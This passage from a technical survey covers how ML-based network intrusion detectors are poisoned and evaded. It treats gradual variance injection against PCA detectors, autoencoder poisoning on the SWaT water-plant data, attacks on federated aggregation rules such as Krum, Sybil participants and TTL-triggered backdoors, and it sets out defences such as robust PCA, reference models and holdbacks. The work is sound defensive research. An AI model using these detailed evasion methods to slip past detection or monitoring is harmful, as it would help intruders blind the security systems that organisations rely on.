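An attack of 100 units at right angles to the subspace scores 10,000. If poisoning rotates the subspace until the angle is 30 degrees, the same attack scores 2,500. With a threshold of 4,000, the detector would catch the attack before the poisoning and miss it afterwards.

PCA follows variation, so the attacker turns the subspace by adding traffic that varies along the route of the planned flood. A steady increase would not work, because PCA subtracts the mean first. For example, if a link carries 80, 100 and 120 units in three intervals, the variance is about 267. Adding 10 units to each interval leaves the variance unchanged, but adding all 30 units to the busiest interval raises it to about 867.

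In the paper's main attack, the attacker controls the site where the flood will enter the network, observes the traffic there, and adds more whenever the link is busier than average. The attacker can't remove or delay other people's traffic.

The researchers also considered an unrealistically powerful attacker who knows all past and future traffic and can add more on any link. Under some simplifying assumptions, even this attacker does best by adding traffic only along the route of the planned flood. An attacker who controls only the entry point knows less but can already add traffic along that route.

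### How many attacks the detector missed

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), an earlier abstract by the same group, gives the results for an attacker who observes only one site. The table combines these results with those from 2009 for the attacker who knows everything.

| Poisoning | Extra traffic on the poisoned links | Attacks missed |
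|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4% |
| One week, attacker observes one site | 4% on average | about 8% |
| One week, attacker observes one site | 10% on average | 24% |
| One week, attacker knows all traffic | 10% on average | 38% |
| One week, attacker knows all traffic | 30% on average | about 90% |
| Gradual, over three weeks | Grows by 5% from week to week | 50% |

In the 2009 tests, the researchers simulated a flood on each of the 144 routes between sites during each of the 2,016 intervals and averaged the results. They chose two weeks of data on which the unpoisoned detector missed unusually few attacks, so it would probably have missed more than 4 per cent in ordinary use.

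*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) describes gradual poisoning schedules in which the attacker increases the amount of added traffic by 1, 2, 5 or 15 per cent a week. Each week the detector discards whatever it flags and retrains on the rest. The two faster schedules substantially raised the share of missed attacks within a few weeks. The two slower ones took many weeks to do the same but were harder to notice.

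The group ran its 2009 tests of gradual poisoning on artificial data in which every week followed the same underlying pattern. Real Abilene traffic changed so much over six months that the PCA detector didn't work reliably from one week to the next, even without an attacker. The researchers argue that steady data should be an easy case for PCA, so its failure on such data is strong evidence against it. That argument is reasonable, but the tests are weak evidence of how long gradual poisoning would take on a real network, where legitimate changes in traffic could hide the attack or undo it.

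The group tried using more directions and reported in 2008 that this was not a useful defence. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues, in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, also found PCA detectors difficult to tune on real backbone traffic.

### Measuring spread with medians

The defence in the 2009 paper, also called Antidote, replaces variance with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which a few extreme values can't inflate. The MAD is the median distance of the values from their median. For the link that carried 80, 100 and 120 units, the distances are 20, 0 and 20, so the MAD is 20. After the attacker adds 30 units to the peak, the distances are 20, 0 and 50, and the MAD is still 20. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, rises from about 16 to 29.

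Antidote finds its directions with PCA-GRID, an algorithm that Croux and colleagues published in 2007. It centres the data on a form of median and searches for the directions in which the data have the largest median absolute deviation (MAD). There is no quick formula for these directions, so the algorithm tries a grid of angles and narrows the search around the best one.

The original detector also sets its threshold on the assumption that residuals follow a normal distribution. On Abilene, very large residuals were more common than that distribution predicts. With PCA-GRID, the old threshold was so low that it would have flagged too much ordinary traffic. Antidote fits a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values, and estimates its centre and spread with the median and the MAD.

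When the attacker who observes one site added 10 per cent more traffic, the trade-off between detection and false alarms became much worse for ordinary PCA but only slightly for Antidote. Nelson reports that Antidote protected nearly all routes better and lost little accuracy on clean data. That makes it a good replacement for ordinary PCA, although the same group designed both the defence and the attacks.

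The MAD has a breakdown point of 50 per cent, which on a backbone refers to time intervals rather than sites. An attacker who controls one site can alter the traffic in every interval. The main attack adds traffic only when the link is busy, so it leaves many intervals untouched. An attacker who knows about the MAD could spread the added traffic over most of the week, which would exceed the breakdown point and remove its guarantee.

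### Why PCA did well in the 2026 benchmark

PCA still performed well in the SWaT benchmark by Ozbek and colleagues, where nobody had chosen the attack records to rotate its principal components. On Abilene, the attacker added all the extra variation along the one direction the later flood would use.

The two studies also measured different things. The benchmark scored detection across all the attacks in the dataset, so poisoning that hid just one of them might barely have changed its score. The Abilene tests measured whether the detector still caught the particular flood the attacker had prepared for.

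A team that expects deliberate poisoning should therefore use a robust version of PCA and check each update.

PCA needs a limit on extreme values as well as on the number of records from each host, because a record's contribution to the variance grows with the square of its distance from the mean. Suppose 2 per cent of the training records lie ten times as far from the mean as a typical record does. They contribute 0.02 × 100 = 2 units of variance, about two thirds of the total, while all the other records contribute 0.98. If the team caps every value at three times the typical distance, the extreme records contribute only 0.18 units, or about 16 per cent. The cap also flattens legitimate peaks, so a nightly backup may cause more false alarms.

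### Neural detectors in a water plant

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, studied autoencoders that kept learning from an industrial plant's data. Their detector resisted poisoning meant to hide any of the ten relevant attacks in the SWaT dataset. They suggested that neural detectors in physical systems might be more robust than those for malware or images.

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021), a follow-up, found much less resistance to poisoning. In both papers the attacker falsifies sensor readings, for example by reporting a low water level so that the plant keeps filling a tank that is already full. The plant's controller and the detector receive the same false readings. The detector retrains only on data that raised no alert, and the attacker knows everything about the detector.

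The attacker needs a series of signals that lead from normal readings to the false ones. The simpler of the two methods, interpolation, creates a signal partway between the normal and false readings. If the current detector would flag it, the attacker moves it closer to normal. If not, the detector trains on it, and the attacker builds the next signal from that one. The process ends when the detector no longer flags the planned attack.

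The other method, back-gradient optimization, retraces the training steps in reverse to calculate how a small change in the poisoned signal would alter the network's parameters and therefore its error on the planned attack. On artificial waves it usually allowed larger attacks than interpolation, but on the plant data it did no better.

The follow-up simulated seven SWaT attacks on water-level sensors. The table shows how many poisoned signals the attacker needed when the autoencoder processed sequences of 2 or 30 readings. "Failed" means the method found no solution within 300 rounds.

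| SWaT attack | False water level | Threshold | Interpolation, 2 readings | Interpolation, 30 readings | Back-gradient, 30 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Rises slowly | 0.1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 7 | Jumps to very high | 0.2 | 1 | 15 | 11 |
| 16 | Falls slowly | 0.1 | 3 | Failed | Failed |
| 31 | Drops to low | 0.1 | 11 | 39 | Failed |
| 32 | Jumps to very high | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 33 | Jumps to high | 0.2 | 2 | 19 | Failed |
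| 36 | Drops to very low | 0.2 | 1 | 32 | 9 |

Attack 16 was the only one on which both methods failed, and only with the stricter threshold of 0.1 and sequences of at least 10 readings. At the default threshold of 0.2, poisoning one or two signals was enough to hide the attack at any sequence length, because a slow change produces only a small error even without poisoning.

Kravchik and colleagues tested three defences:

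- A lower threshold made the attacker use more signals and blocked some attacks completely. On SWaT, the threshold could go as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms. A company's laptops would probably leave less room to lower it.
- Longer sequences usually slowed the attacker down. The paper gives the cost as a 2 to 4 per cent lower detection score. Its own table shows the average F1 falling from 0.846 with single readings to between 0.824 and 0.831, which is a loss of about 2 to 3 per cent.
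- Two detectors with different sequence lengths, either of which could raise an alert, were harder to poison than one. For the larger of two test attacks on artificial data, the attacker needed 8 signals against the short detector, 5 against the long one and 62 against both together. The attack still succeeded.

All three defences delay the attacker, which helps only if the team uses the extra time to find the compromise. In many of the tests on artificial data, the attacker had to send several times as much poisoned data as the original training set contained. In a real plant, an operator might notice this, or ordinary changes might spoil the effect. Each round of the attacker's calculations also took about 28 to 84 seconds on a cloud machine, which is too slow to prepare the poison in real time.

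These were small networks, and the attacker controlled one simulated sensor. Still, the two papers used the same two kinds of attack on the same dataset and got nearly opposite results, so a detector may still be vulnerable even if its own team tries to poison it and fails.

### Ten weekly shifts of 2 per cent

Suppose the example company's detector has learned to accept up to 10 gigabytes of outgoing data a day from a laptop. An attacker wants to steal 12 gigabytes a day. Before the team installs a new version, it checks that the limit has changed by no more than 3 per cent from the previous version. The laptops the attacker controls send just enough data to raise the limit by 2 per cent a week.

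| Week | Accepted daily volume | Change from previous version | Change from original version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 GB | – | – |
| 1 | 10.20 GB | 2% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 10.40 GB | 2% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 10.82 GB | 2% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 11.04 GB | 2% | 10.4% |
| 9 | 11.95 GB | 2% | 19.5% |
| 10 | 12.19 GB | 2% | 21.9% |

Every update passes the check, but the weekly 2 per cent increases compound. After ten weeks the limit has risen by about 22 per cent (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22), and the theft no longer raises an alert.

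To prevent this, the team can keep a reference model, an earlier version that it has examined carefully and doesn't retrain. It compares each candidate with both the previous version and the reference. If it allows a total change of 10 per cent from the reference, it rejects the candidate in week 5, and the accepted volume stays at 10.82 gigabytes. A slower attacker will take longer to reach the limit but can't go past it unless the team replaces the reference.

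Most detectors don't have a single number like this to compare, but the team can run both models on the same fixed set of harmless records and staged intrusions and compare the scores as well as the verdicts. If an intrusion scores 120 against a threshold of 100 and its score falls by 2 per cent a week, the detector still flags it after nine weeks, at about 100.05, but misses it in week 10, at about 98. Checking only for alerts would not have revealed the decline before the detector missed the intrusion.

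The reference can also help select training data. If the team trains only on records that both the current version and the reference accept, a poisoned current version can't by itself let more extreme records into the training data. However, the detector won't learn any legitimate behaviour that the reference flags as abnormal.

If an investigation finds an intrusion whose score fell steadily while every update passed the comparison with the reference, the comparison has failed. This can happen when the fixed set contains nothing like the intrusion, so the team should regularly add new examples to it. Hidden triggers need separate tests before release, because a model that contains one can still give normal scores to every record in the set.

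Legitimate change also uses up the 10 per cent allowance. If normal data volumes grow by 1 per cent a week, they exceed it in week 10 without any attacker. The team then has to decide whether to replace the reference, using evidence that the compromised hosts can't write, such as purchase records, software rollout plans and traffic counts from network equipment. Replacing it automatically every three months would let an attacker gain 10 per cent each time, which compounds to about 46 per cent in a year.

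### Holding data back

A holdback is a delay between collecting records and training on them. Suppose the company waits 30 days, and an attacker takes over the 20 laptops on 1 March. If the team discovers this on 26 March, the detector has not yet trained on any of the laptops' records from after the takeover, and the team can delete them from the waiting data. If the team takes 45 days to discover the intrusion, the detector may already have trained on about 15 days of those records.

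Records waiting to be used for retraining should stay in storage that the hosts can't change. When the team finds a compromised host, it should remove everything the host sent since the earliest plausible date of the takeover, not just since the first alert.

If an investigation finds that an intrusion began more than 30 days before its discovery, the holdback was too short, and the team has to treat every version trained since the intrusion's first records became eligible as suspect. The holdback keeps each record out of training for only 30 days, so it works best in a company that usually finds intrusions quickly. A team can choose the holdback's length by looking at how long past intrusions went unnoticed, although this leaves out any it never found.

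Holding back recent data from training leaves the detector outdated. If the company installs a new accounting package on 300 hosts and each host sets off one false alert a day, a detector that retrains weekly without a holdback produces up to about 2,100 false alerts before it adapts. With a 30-day holdback, it produces at least 9,000.

### Tracing a change to its source

Even if every host has the same total weight in the training data, 20 compromised laptops can still shift the detector in the same direction every week, so the team also needs to find out which records caused a change.

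Nelson describes Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), a test he developed for the SpamBayes filter. RONI trains small filters with and without each new message and compares how well they classify other messages. If adding the message makes the results unusually bad, RONI leaves it out of the training set.

RONI rejected all the attack messages full of dictionary words. It worked much less well against messages aimed at one future email, rejecting only 7 per cent when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the words in that email and 25 per cent when the attacker had guessed all of them. Even then, the filter marked about 79 per cent of the targeted emails as spam or uncertain. The test messages may have had little in common with the targeted email, so most of the damage didn't show up in them.

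Testing an update to an intrusion detector on a broad sample of records will reveal damage to the whole detector but may miss a change that hides a single intrusion.

RONI also rejected about 3 per cent of harmless messages, and the filter's accuracy on legitimate mail fell from 98 to 95 per cent. In Nelson's experiment, each decision required training six small filters. A company with a million records a day couldn't test every record this way, but it could test groups of hosts by leaving out one group at a time. With 50 groups and six models per group, it would train 300 models for each update.

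Leaving out one group at a time can fail if the attacker's hosts are spread across groups. If 20 compromised laptops in 17 groups send the same pattern, removing any one group leaves the pattern in the other 16, and the detector may hardly change. The team can more directly find the records whose scores fell most between the reference and the candidate, then list the hosts that supplied similar training data. If 20 laptops supplied nearly all of it, the team should check them before accepting the update.

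A small group of hosts can also change the detector for innocent reasons, for example when one department gets new software. The team would have to investigate or postpone such detector updates, and that department would get more false alarms in the meantime. The method fails if the change comes from attacker records that the team attributed to honest hosts, such as an outsider's requests to a web server.

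### When to stop learning

To apply Kloft and Laskov's rule of restoring an earlier version when false alarms rise, the team needs records it knows are harmless. It could run a few closely guarded machines that perform ordinary office tasks and treat nearly every alert from them as false. If they produce 5,000 records a week and the usual false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, the team can expect about 50 alerts a week, typically varying by about 7. If the threshold for restoring the earlier version is 75 alerts, or 1.5 per cent, random variation alone would rarely reach it.

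The team should compare the rate with the reference's rate, since a rise of 0.1 percentage points a week is as easy to miss as a 2 per cent shift in volume. The team also has to keep the guarded machines up to date, because if they don't run the programs that employees use, they won't show the false alarms that employees' machines cause.

A steady false-alarm rate doesn't show that an update is safe. Kravchik and colleagues required their poisoning to cause no false alarms on normal data. If the detector started to raise any, the back-gradient program added clean data until the false alarms stopped. A rule that stops learning when false alarms rise would therefore have missed the poisoning. The team should also stop learning if staged intrusions score lower while false alarms stay the same.

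While retraining is paused, the last accepted version of the detector should keep scoring records. That version gradually becomes outdated, so the team should set a deadline for finding out what triggered the pause, or the pause could become permanent.

Some companies use a separate drift detector to decide when data have changed enough to require retraining, which gives attackers another target. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies attacks on drift detectors for malware classifiers and notes that these detectors use different techniques from the classifiers. Testing a classifier therefore doesn't automatically test its drift detector. A team can let the drift detector suggest an update, but the update should still pass the other checks.

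### Keeping versions to return to

Rolling back to last week's detector may not be safe. In the ten-week example, it would lower the accepted volume only from 12.19 to 11.95 gigabytes. The team needs a version from before the first poisoned record, so it has to keep at least ten weeks of versions, and preferably many more. The frozen reference can be one of them.

Each saved version should include the model, its threshold, the code that computes its features and a list of its training records. Without the list, the team can't tell which versions were trained on data from a host later found to be compromised. The account that runs the weekly retraining should be able to add versions but not change or delete old ones. Otherwise, an attacker who takes over that account could corrupt the safe versions the team would need to restore.

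The team should regularly load an old version and run it on the fixed set of records. If it won't start, gives different scores than before, or misses an intrusion it used to catch, the team can't use it as a safe state. Storing old versions is usually a small problem compared with the false alarms they raise, because they weren't trained on the programs the company has installed since.

### Letting honest change through

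With a 30-day holdback and weekly retraining, the new accounting package may not appear in the training data until about five weeks after installation. If the reference rejects its records, they will be left out until someone reviews them.

The team can reduce the false alarms by adding a temporary exception outside the detector. The software rollout plan lists the 300 hosts that will get the package, the rollout date, and the connections the package should make. The exception can suppress alerts for only those connections on those hosts and expire after six weeks. The detector still scores all other activity on the hosts as usual.

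Anyone who takes over the accounting package in those six weeks can use the permitted connections without raising an alert. The team should therefore keep recording the suppressed alerts and compare the number of hosts triggering them with the number in the rollout plan. If 340 hosts show the pattern but only 300 received the package, the team should find out why the other 40 show it before training on any of those records.

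## Training one detector across many sites when some are compromised

To trace a harmful change in a detector to its source, a team has to be able to read the training records. Organisations that want to train one detector together often can't share theirs, because network traffic gives away customers, staff and weak points. Federated learning lets each site keep its records and send only changes to the model. Every round has the same steps:

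1. A central server sends the current model to the sites.
2. Each site trains the model further on its own records.
3. Each site returns an update, which lists how much each of the model's parameters changed.
4. The server combines the updates, applies the result to the model and starts the next round.

Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026), in *PVBRF-ID*, simulated training one detector across ten oilfield sites with Edge-IIoTset, a public dataset of industrial network traffic with 14 kinds of attack. The shared detector reached a macro-averaged F1 of 0.706, compared with 0.536 for sites that trained alone and 0.716 for a detector trained on all the data in one place. Sites gained most on attacks they had rarely seen. For example, the shared detector caught 61 per cent of password attacks, while one site's own detector caught 38 per cent.

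But the server never sees the sites' data, so it can't cap the records from one host, relabel a sample or compare time slices. It has only a list of numbers for each site, 2,319 of them in this small model.

Aljumaily and colleagues could use even those numbers, when sent unprotected, to estimate which kinds of traffic each site had seen. A site's most over-represented traffic class was among their top three guesses 70 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. Sites can encrypt their updates so that the server learns only the total, but then the server can't compare updates from different sites, as most defences require.

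### Poisoned records and altered updates

An attacker who controls a few laptops at a site can put misleading records into its training data without changing the training program, which *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) calls data poisoning. If the attacker controls the training program, they can skip the training and send any numbers as the site's update, which the paper calls model poisoning. Data poisoning usually does less damage per site, because the update still has to be one that training could produce, but it requires much less access.

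Suppose eight of ten sites are honest and send an update of +1 for one parameter, while the other two send −4. The average is (8 × 1 − 2 × 4)/10 = 0, so the model stops learning. If three sites send −4, the average is −0.5, and the model gets worse each round. When Aljumaily and colleagues had two of ten sites reverse their updates and multiply them by four, the averaged detector's F1 fell from 0.706 to 0.091.

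Remote attestation of the training program could limit an attacker to poisoning the records it trains on, unless the attacker takes over the program while it runs. Attestation wouldn't stop a site from training on events that never happened. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), a study of water systems, tested updates from replayed and rearranged telemetry. A trimmed mean admitted only 34 per cent of the hostile updates, but performance still fell by just over 5 points under three of the four attacks.

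### Rules for combining updates

With plain averaging, one hostile site can shift the result by any amount. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits how much a minority of sites can influence the result. Two such rules are the coordinate-wise median and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which take the median or trimmed mean of the sites' values for each parameter separately.

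Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues published in 2017, evaluates each update as a whole. It is designed for cases where at most f of the n updates are hostile. For each update, the server finds the n − f − 2 nearest other updates and adds up the squared distances to them. It then applies the update with the smallest total and discards the others.

With n = 10 sites, f = 3 of them compromised, Krum compares each update with its 10 − 3 − 2 = 5 nearest neighbours. All five neighbours of an honest update can be honest, because there are six other honest updates. There are only two other hostile updates for a hostile one to have as neighbours, so at least three of its five must be honest, and its total is low only if it lies close to them.

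For a single parameter, the seven honest sites might send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, while the three hostile sites each send −9. Krum picks 1.0 because it has the lowest score, 4 × 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.08, whereas each hostile update scores about 292.

If the attackers all send 0.85 instead, each of their updates scores 0.0075 and the best honest update scores 0.0175, so Krum picks a hostile update. That does no harm here, because 0.85 is within the honest range. But in a model with thousands of parameters, attackers can stay close to the honest updates overall and still push the model in a direction they choose. *Bypassing Krum* (2026) reports an attack of this kind that consistently got past Krum on image datasets.

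Multi-Krum averages several selected updates instead of using only one. Neither Krum nor the trimmed mean stops a strong backdoor, according to *When Does Trust Help?* (2026).

| Rule | Condition | Most hostile sites it can withstand out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | No hostile sites | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | f < n/2 | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | f is no larger than the number trimmed at each end, which must be below n/2 | 4 |
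| Krum | n > 2f + 2 | 3 |

An attacker within these limits can still do some damage. Krum and the trimmed mean also need f in advance, as *PoCQ* (2026) points out, and a real server doesn't know it.

With only four sites, Krum's condition fails even for a single attacker. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested Krum on a group of that size and found that its results varied widely under attacks on overall accuracy. In some runs Krum selected updates from honest sites, and in others it selected an attacker's enlarged update.

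### Scores under attack

Several studies of intrusion detection have compared new defences with these rules. In *WeiDetect* (Sameera, Vinod and colleagues, 2025), the server tests each site's model on validation records that only the server holds, and combines the models that do best. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defense Against Byzantine Attacks and Concept Drift in IIoT* (Alhelou, Singh and Wang) averages the updates until one looks abnormally large, then switches to Krum. In *FLIFRA* (Anley, Genovese and colleagues), each site removes outliers from its own data, and the server then gives less weight to sites whose updates have been far from the median.

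The table gives one severe setting from each study. The tasks differ, so the F1 scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Dataset | Hostile sites | Averaging | Krum | Study's own defence | Did the attackers adapt to the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sameera and colleagues | CIC-Darknet2020 | 3 of 20 | 0.742 | 0.753 | 0.881 | No |
| Alhelou and colleagues | Edge-IIoTset | 40% | 0.428 | 0.827 | 0.828 (separate hardware test) | Not clear |
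| Anley and colleagues | CIC-IDS2018 | 40% | 0.857 | 0.893 | 0.949 | No |
| Aljumaily and colleagues | Edge-IIoTset | 3 of 10 | 0.046 | 0.693 (multi-Krum) | 0.641 | Yes, to the study's own defence |

The attackers in the WeiDetect tests could change training records but not updates, and couldn't see how the server combined the models. WeiDetect fits a Weibull distribution to the validation scores and keeps a set number of models with the highest cumulative probabilities. Cumulative probability rises with the score, so simply keeping the highest-scoring models would give the same selection. The gain therefore seems to come from the validation records, which the server must be able to trust. The researchers chose records that a model already classified correctly with more than 90 per cent confidence, which leaves out the hard cases.

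On a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, WeiDetect scored only slightly higher than averaging (0.932 against 0.918 in a comparable test). The median and the trimmed mean scored lower than averaging, at 0.875 and 0.889.

In another test on this dataset, the hostile sites relabelled records of one attack class. Krum's overall F1 hardly changed, from 0.935 when they flipped 10 per cent of the labels to 0.933 when they flipped half, but its detection rate for that class fell from around 86 per cent to about 14 per cent.

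The figure of 0.828 from Alhelou and colleagues comes from a four-round test on five Raspberry Pi computers, two of them hostile. It includes the first round, when the system detected no attackers and used plain averaging. The scores in the next three rounds were 0.831, 0.824 and 0.820, so performance was still falling when the test ended.

Five sites with two attackers don't meet Krum's condition, which requires at least seven sites for two attackers. If the server sets f, the assumed number of attackers, to 2, Krum compares each update with only one neighbour. Two attackers who send identical updates then score zero, and Krum selects their update. In this test, one attacker multiplied its update by ten and the other reversed its signs, so their updates didn't resemble each other. In simulations, the system's F1 was 0.821 with 40 per cent of sites hostile and 0.434 with half hostile.

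The switch depends only on the size of an update, which does not change when every sign is reversed. It also makes a round under attack slower than if the server always ran Krum, because detection adds two to three seconds to Krum's eight.

With FLIFRA, each site runs the first filter itself, so an attacker who controls the site can turn it off. The server's part of the defence keeps a reputation for each site:

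new reputation = α × old reputation + (1 − α) × closeness to the median

An attacker can build up a good reputation and then use it to get harmful updates accepted. If α were 0.9 and the server ignored sites below 0.5, a site with a perfect reputation of 1 could send the most distant update every round and still influence the model for six rounds. Anley and colleagues don't report testing this. They compared their method with WeiDetect, which scored slightly higher on one of three datasets, UNSW-NB15, when 40 per cent of sites were hostile (0.933 against 0.929).

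### Attackers who know the defence

Aljumaily and colleagues give the clearest test of attackers who adapt to the defense. In their system, each site splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends one to each of two servers, so neither server can read the update alone. The servers train on 1,500 trusted traffic flows to produce a reference update. They accept a site's update if it is at most 3.5 times as long as the reference and doesn't point too far away from it. The attackers knew these limits and stayed just inside them, and the servers never rejected their updates.

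Under plain averaging, F1 fell to 0.393 with two attackers and 0.046 with three. A typical honest update was 1.22 times as long as the reference during calibration, and a hostile one was about 3.3 times as long, so each attacker had roughly as much influence on the average as 2.7 honest sites. If the attackers pushed in exactly the opposite direction to the honest sites, two would have the influence of about 5.5 honest sites against eight actual ones, and three would have that of about 8.2 against seven. The new system kept F1 at 0.641 with three attackers once the servers also shortened accepted updates to the length of the reference. Multi-Krum did better, at 0.693, but the attackers hadn't designed their updates to defeat it.

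The trusted records were essential. When the servers instead used the previous round's combined update as the reference, the attackers manipulated it until the servers rejected updates from honest sites. With two attackers, the servers rejected 85 per cent of honest updates and F1 fell to 0.012.

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, found that none of the leading defences worked in every situation they tested. Their new attack had 5 to 15 per cent more impact than earlier ones. As with the PCA detectors, a defence's success against attackers who ignore it is weak evidence that it will work against attackers who have studied it.

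### When an honest site looks hostile

Suppose one of ten sites is the first to suffer a new kind of attack, and its analysts label the records correctly. Its update will then lie far from the others, so Krum will probably discard it and the median will largely ignore it. The other nine sites will learn little or nothing about the attack, even though learning about attacks they haven't seen is their main reason for taking part. In a master's thesis on federated intrusion detection, Reines (2026) says that one of the field's main challenges is telling malicious updates from legitimate differences between organisations.

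In runs without any attackers, Aljumaily and colleagues found that Multi-Krum accepted 93.5 per cent of updates from the most typical third of sites but only 40.7 per cent from the least typical third. It was configured to assume three hostile sites, so it discarded three updates in every round even though all ten were honest.

The other defences have similar problems. WeiDetect removes "low-quality" models, which can come from honest sites with few examples of some classes. FLIFRA gives the site furthest from the median a closeness score of zero in every round, even when no one is attacking. The system of Alhelou and colleagues treats a site whose traffic has changed as if it were an attacker. In the water study, Krum admitted no hostile updates but still lost 9.2 points, which *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* attributes to Krum's use of a single site's update.

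Looser limits on the size of updates help both honest sites and attackers. When Aljumaily and colleagues capped updates at 1.5 times the length of the reference, their servers accepted only 33.7 per cent of updates from the least typical sites. At 3.5 times, they accepted 99.6 per cent of those updates, but that limit also let each attacker have as much influence as 2.7 honest sites.

The server can't tell from a site's updates alone whether the records behind them are true. If it repeatedly rejects those updates, its operators can investigate. The site might supply network captures from equipment that the suspected hosts don't control, or describe the attack in its records well enough for others to stage it on a test network. The operators can then add records of the staged attack to their trusted data and train the shared model on them without having to trust the site. Meanwhile, the site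 can run its own model alongside the shared one and accept alerts from either.

### Whether published attacks exaggerate the danger

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that much of the research describes unrealistic attackers. Researchers studying attacks on overall accuracy had commonly assumed that 20 to 50 per cent of participants were hostile. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to reach even 25 per cent. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1 per cent a realistic maximum for participants with poisoned data and 0.01 per cent for those sending altered updates. Even with 1 per cent of participants hostile, robust rules kept the loss of accuracy below 1 per cent in most of their tests. These rules included norm bounding, which shrinks any update whose magnitude exceeds a set limit.

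For groups of up to 100 organisations, they found that poisoned data had no effect even when updates were simply averaged. They also think altered updates are unlikely in such groups, because the members sign contracts and maintain their software professionally. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) likewise criticises studies that assume too many hostile participants.

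Some experiments have found that a shared detector loses little accuracy when a minority of participants are hostile. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) found that poisoned data from up to 5 per cent of participants had a negligible effect on detectors for spam messages and Android malware. When 40 per cent were hostile and each poisoned a quarter of its samples, accuracy fell by only 0.81 and 1.21 per cent. *Federated Learning in Adversarial Environments* (Huang, Otal and Canbaz, 2024) tested groups of three, four and five sites that were learning to detect attacks on industrial equipment, with one site in each group poisoned. The shared model did only slightly worse, and adding honest sites reduced the effect.

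But a detector shared by ten companies has far fewer participants than a phone keyboard, so one break-in makes 10 per cent of them hostile, and two make 20 per cent. Professional maintenance is also weak reassurance, because companies with professional IT staff still get broken into, which is why the detector exists. If the example company's hosts took part individually, the 2 per cent that are compromised would be 20 times the maximum that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for poisoned data. Even in their own results for plain averaging, altered updates from 0.01 per cent of participants reduced accuracy on a handwriting dataset from 83.4 to 73.4 per cent.

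Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides measure different things. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attacks that reduce accuracy on all inputs, whereas an intruder usually needs the detector to miss only one kind of activity. In tests by Sameera and colleagues, three of 20 sites altered a tenth of their records for one class of traffic. Under plain averaging, the model's recognition of that class fell from 76.1 to 3.6 per cent, even though no site altered its model updates directly.

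For a small group of organisations, then, the proportions of compromised sites used in the research are plausible, but the attackers often know more than real ones plausibly could. Yue and colleagues, for example, let attackers read every honest site's data, which an intruder at one company normally couldn't do.

### One attacker with many participants

Any rule that relies on an honest majority fails if an attacker can create enough fake participants, which researchers call a Sybil attack. Suppose ten honest companies train a detector together and an attacker enrols fake companies without breaking into any of the real ones. A trimmed mean that discards three values at each end can fail with four fakes. Krum's condition fails with eight, since the total of 18 participants is not greater than 2 × 8 + 2, and the median fails with ten.

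Fake participants can also be cheap. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) compares them with compromised devices in a system that uses norm bounding. Adding 1,458 fakes, at an assumed dollar each, to 3,400 honest participants reduced accuracy by 17 points. When 5 per cent of participants were hostile, compromised devices reduced accuracy by 3.0 points and fakes by 1.4, but the compromised devices cost $17,000 and the fakes $179.

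Comparing updates with trusted records makes the server less dependent on an honest majority, but fake updates that stay just inside the limits can still outweigh the honest ones when the server averages the accepted updates. *When Does Trust Help?* describes another rule, FoolsGold, which gives less weight to sites whose updates are suspiciously alike. An attacker can try to evade this rule by making the fakes differ from one another, and honest sites with similar traffic may also lose weight.

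Enrolment checks make it harder for an attacker to add participants. A group of companies can verify each member's identity, require a contract and give each organisation one vote, however many servers it runs. A service that trains on individual devices can use remote attestation to tie each participant to a physical security chip. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a phone an attacker could use at about $25, so 1,458 participants would cost roughly $36,000, compared with $1,458 at $1 each.

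Little direct evidence shows how well these enrolment checks work in federated intrusion detection. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already have adequate protection against fake members, and Aljumaily and colleagues exclude fake enrolment from the attacks their system must withstand. The checks also can't detect when an intruder has taken over a genuine member's training server, because the member's certificate is still valid and its vote still counts.

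## Testing a detector for hidden triggers before release

An intruder can plant a backdoor in the shared detector by taking over one member's training server, or just by supplying training records from a few laptops. The intruder puts a chosen pattern, the trigger, into training records that count as normal, then adds the same pattern to a real attack after the detector is released.

An ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor, because the test records don't contain the trigger. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, planted a backdoor in a neural network that classifies network flows. Their trigger used the time-to-live value (TTL), a counter in each packet that limits how many network devices can forward it. The highest TTL in any flow of their dataset was between 62 and 64. They set it to 66 in 1 per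 cent of the data and labelled the malicious flows among them as benign.

| Result for the backdoored network | Flows without the trigger | Flows with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Benign flows classified correctly | 99.48% | 99.98% |
| Malicious flows detected | 91.34% | 5.19% |
| Overall accuracy | 99.29% | 97.79% |

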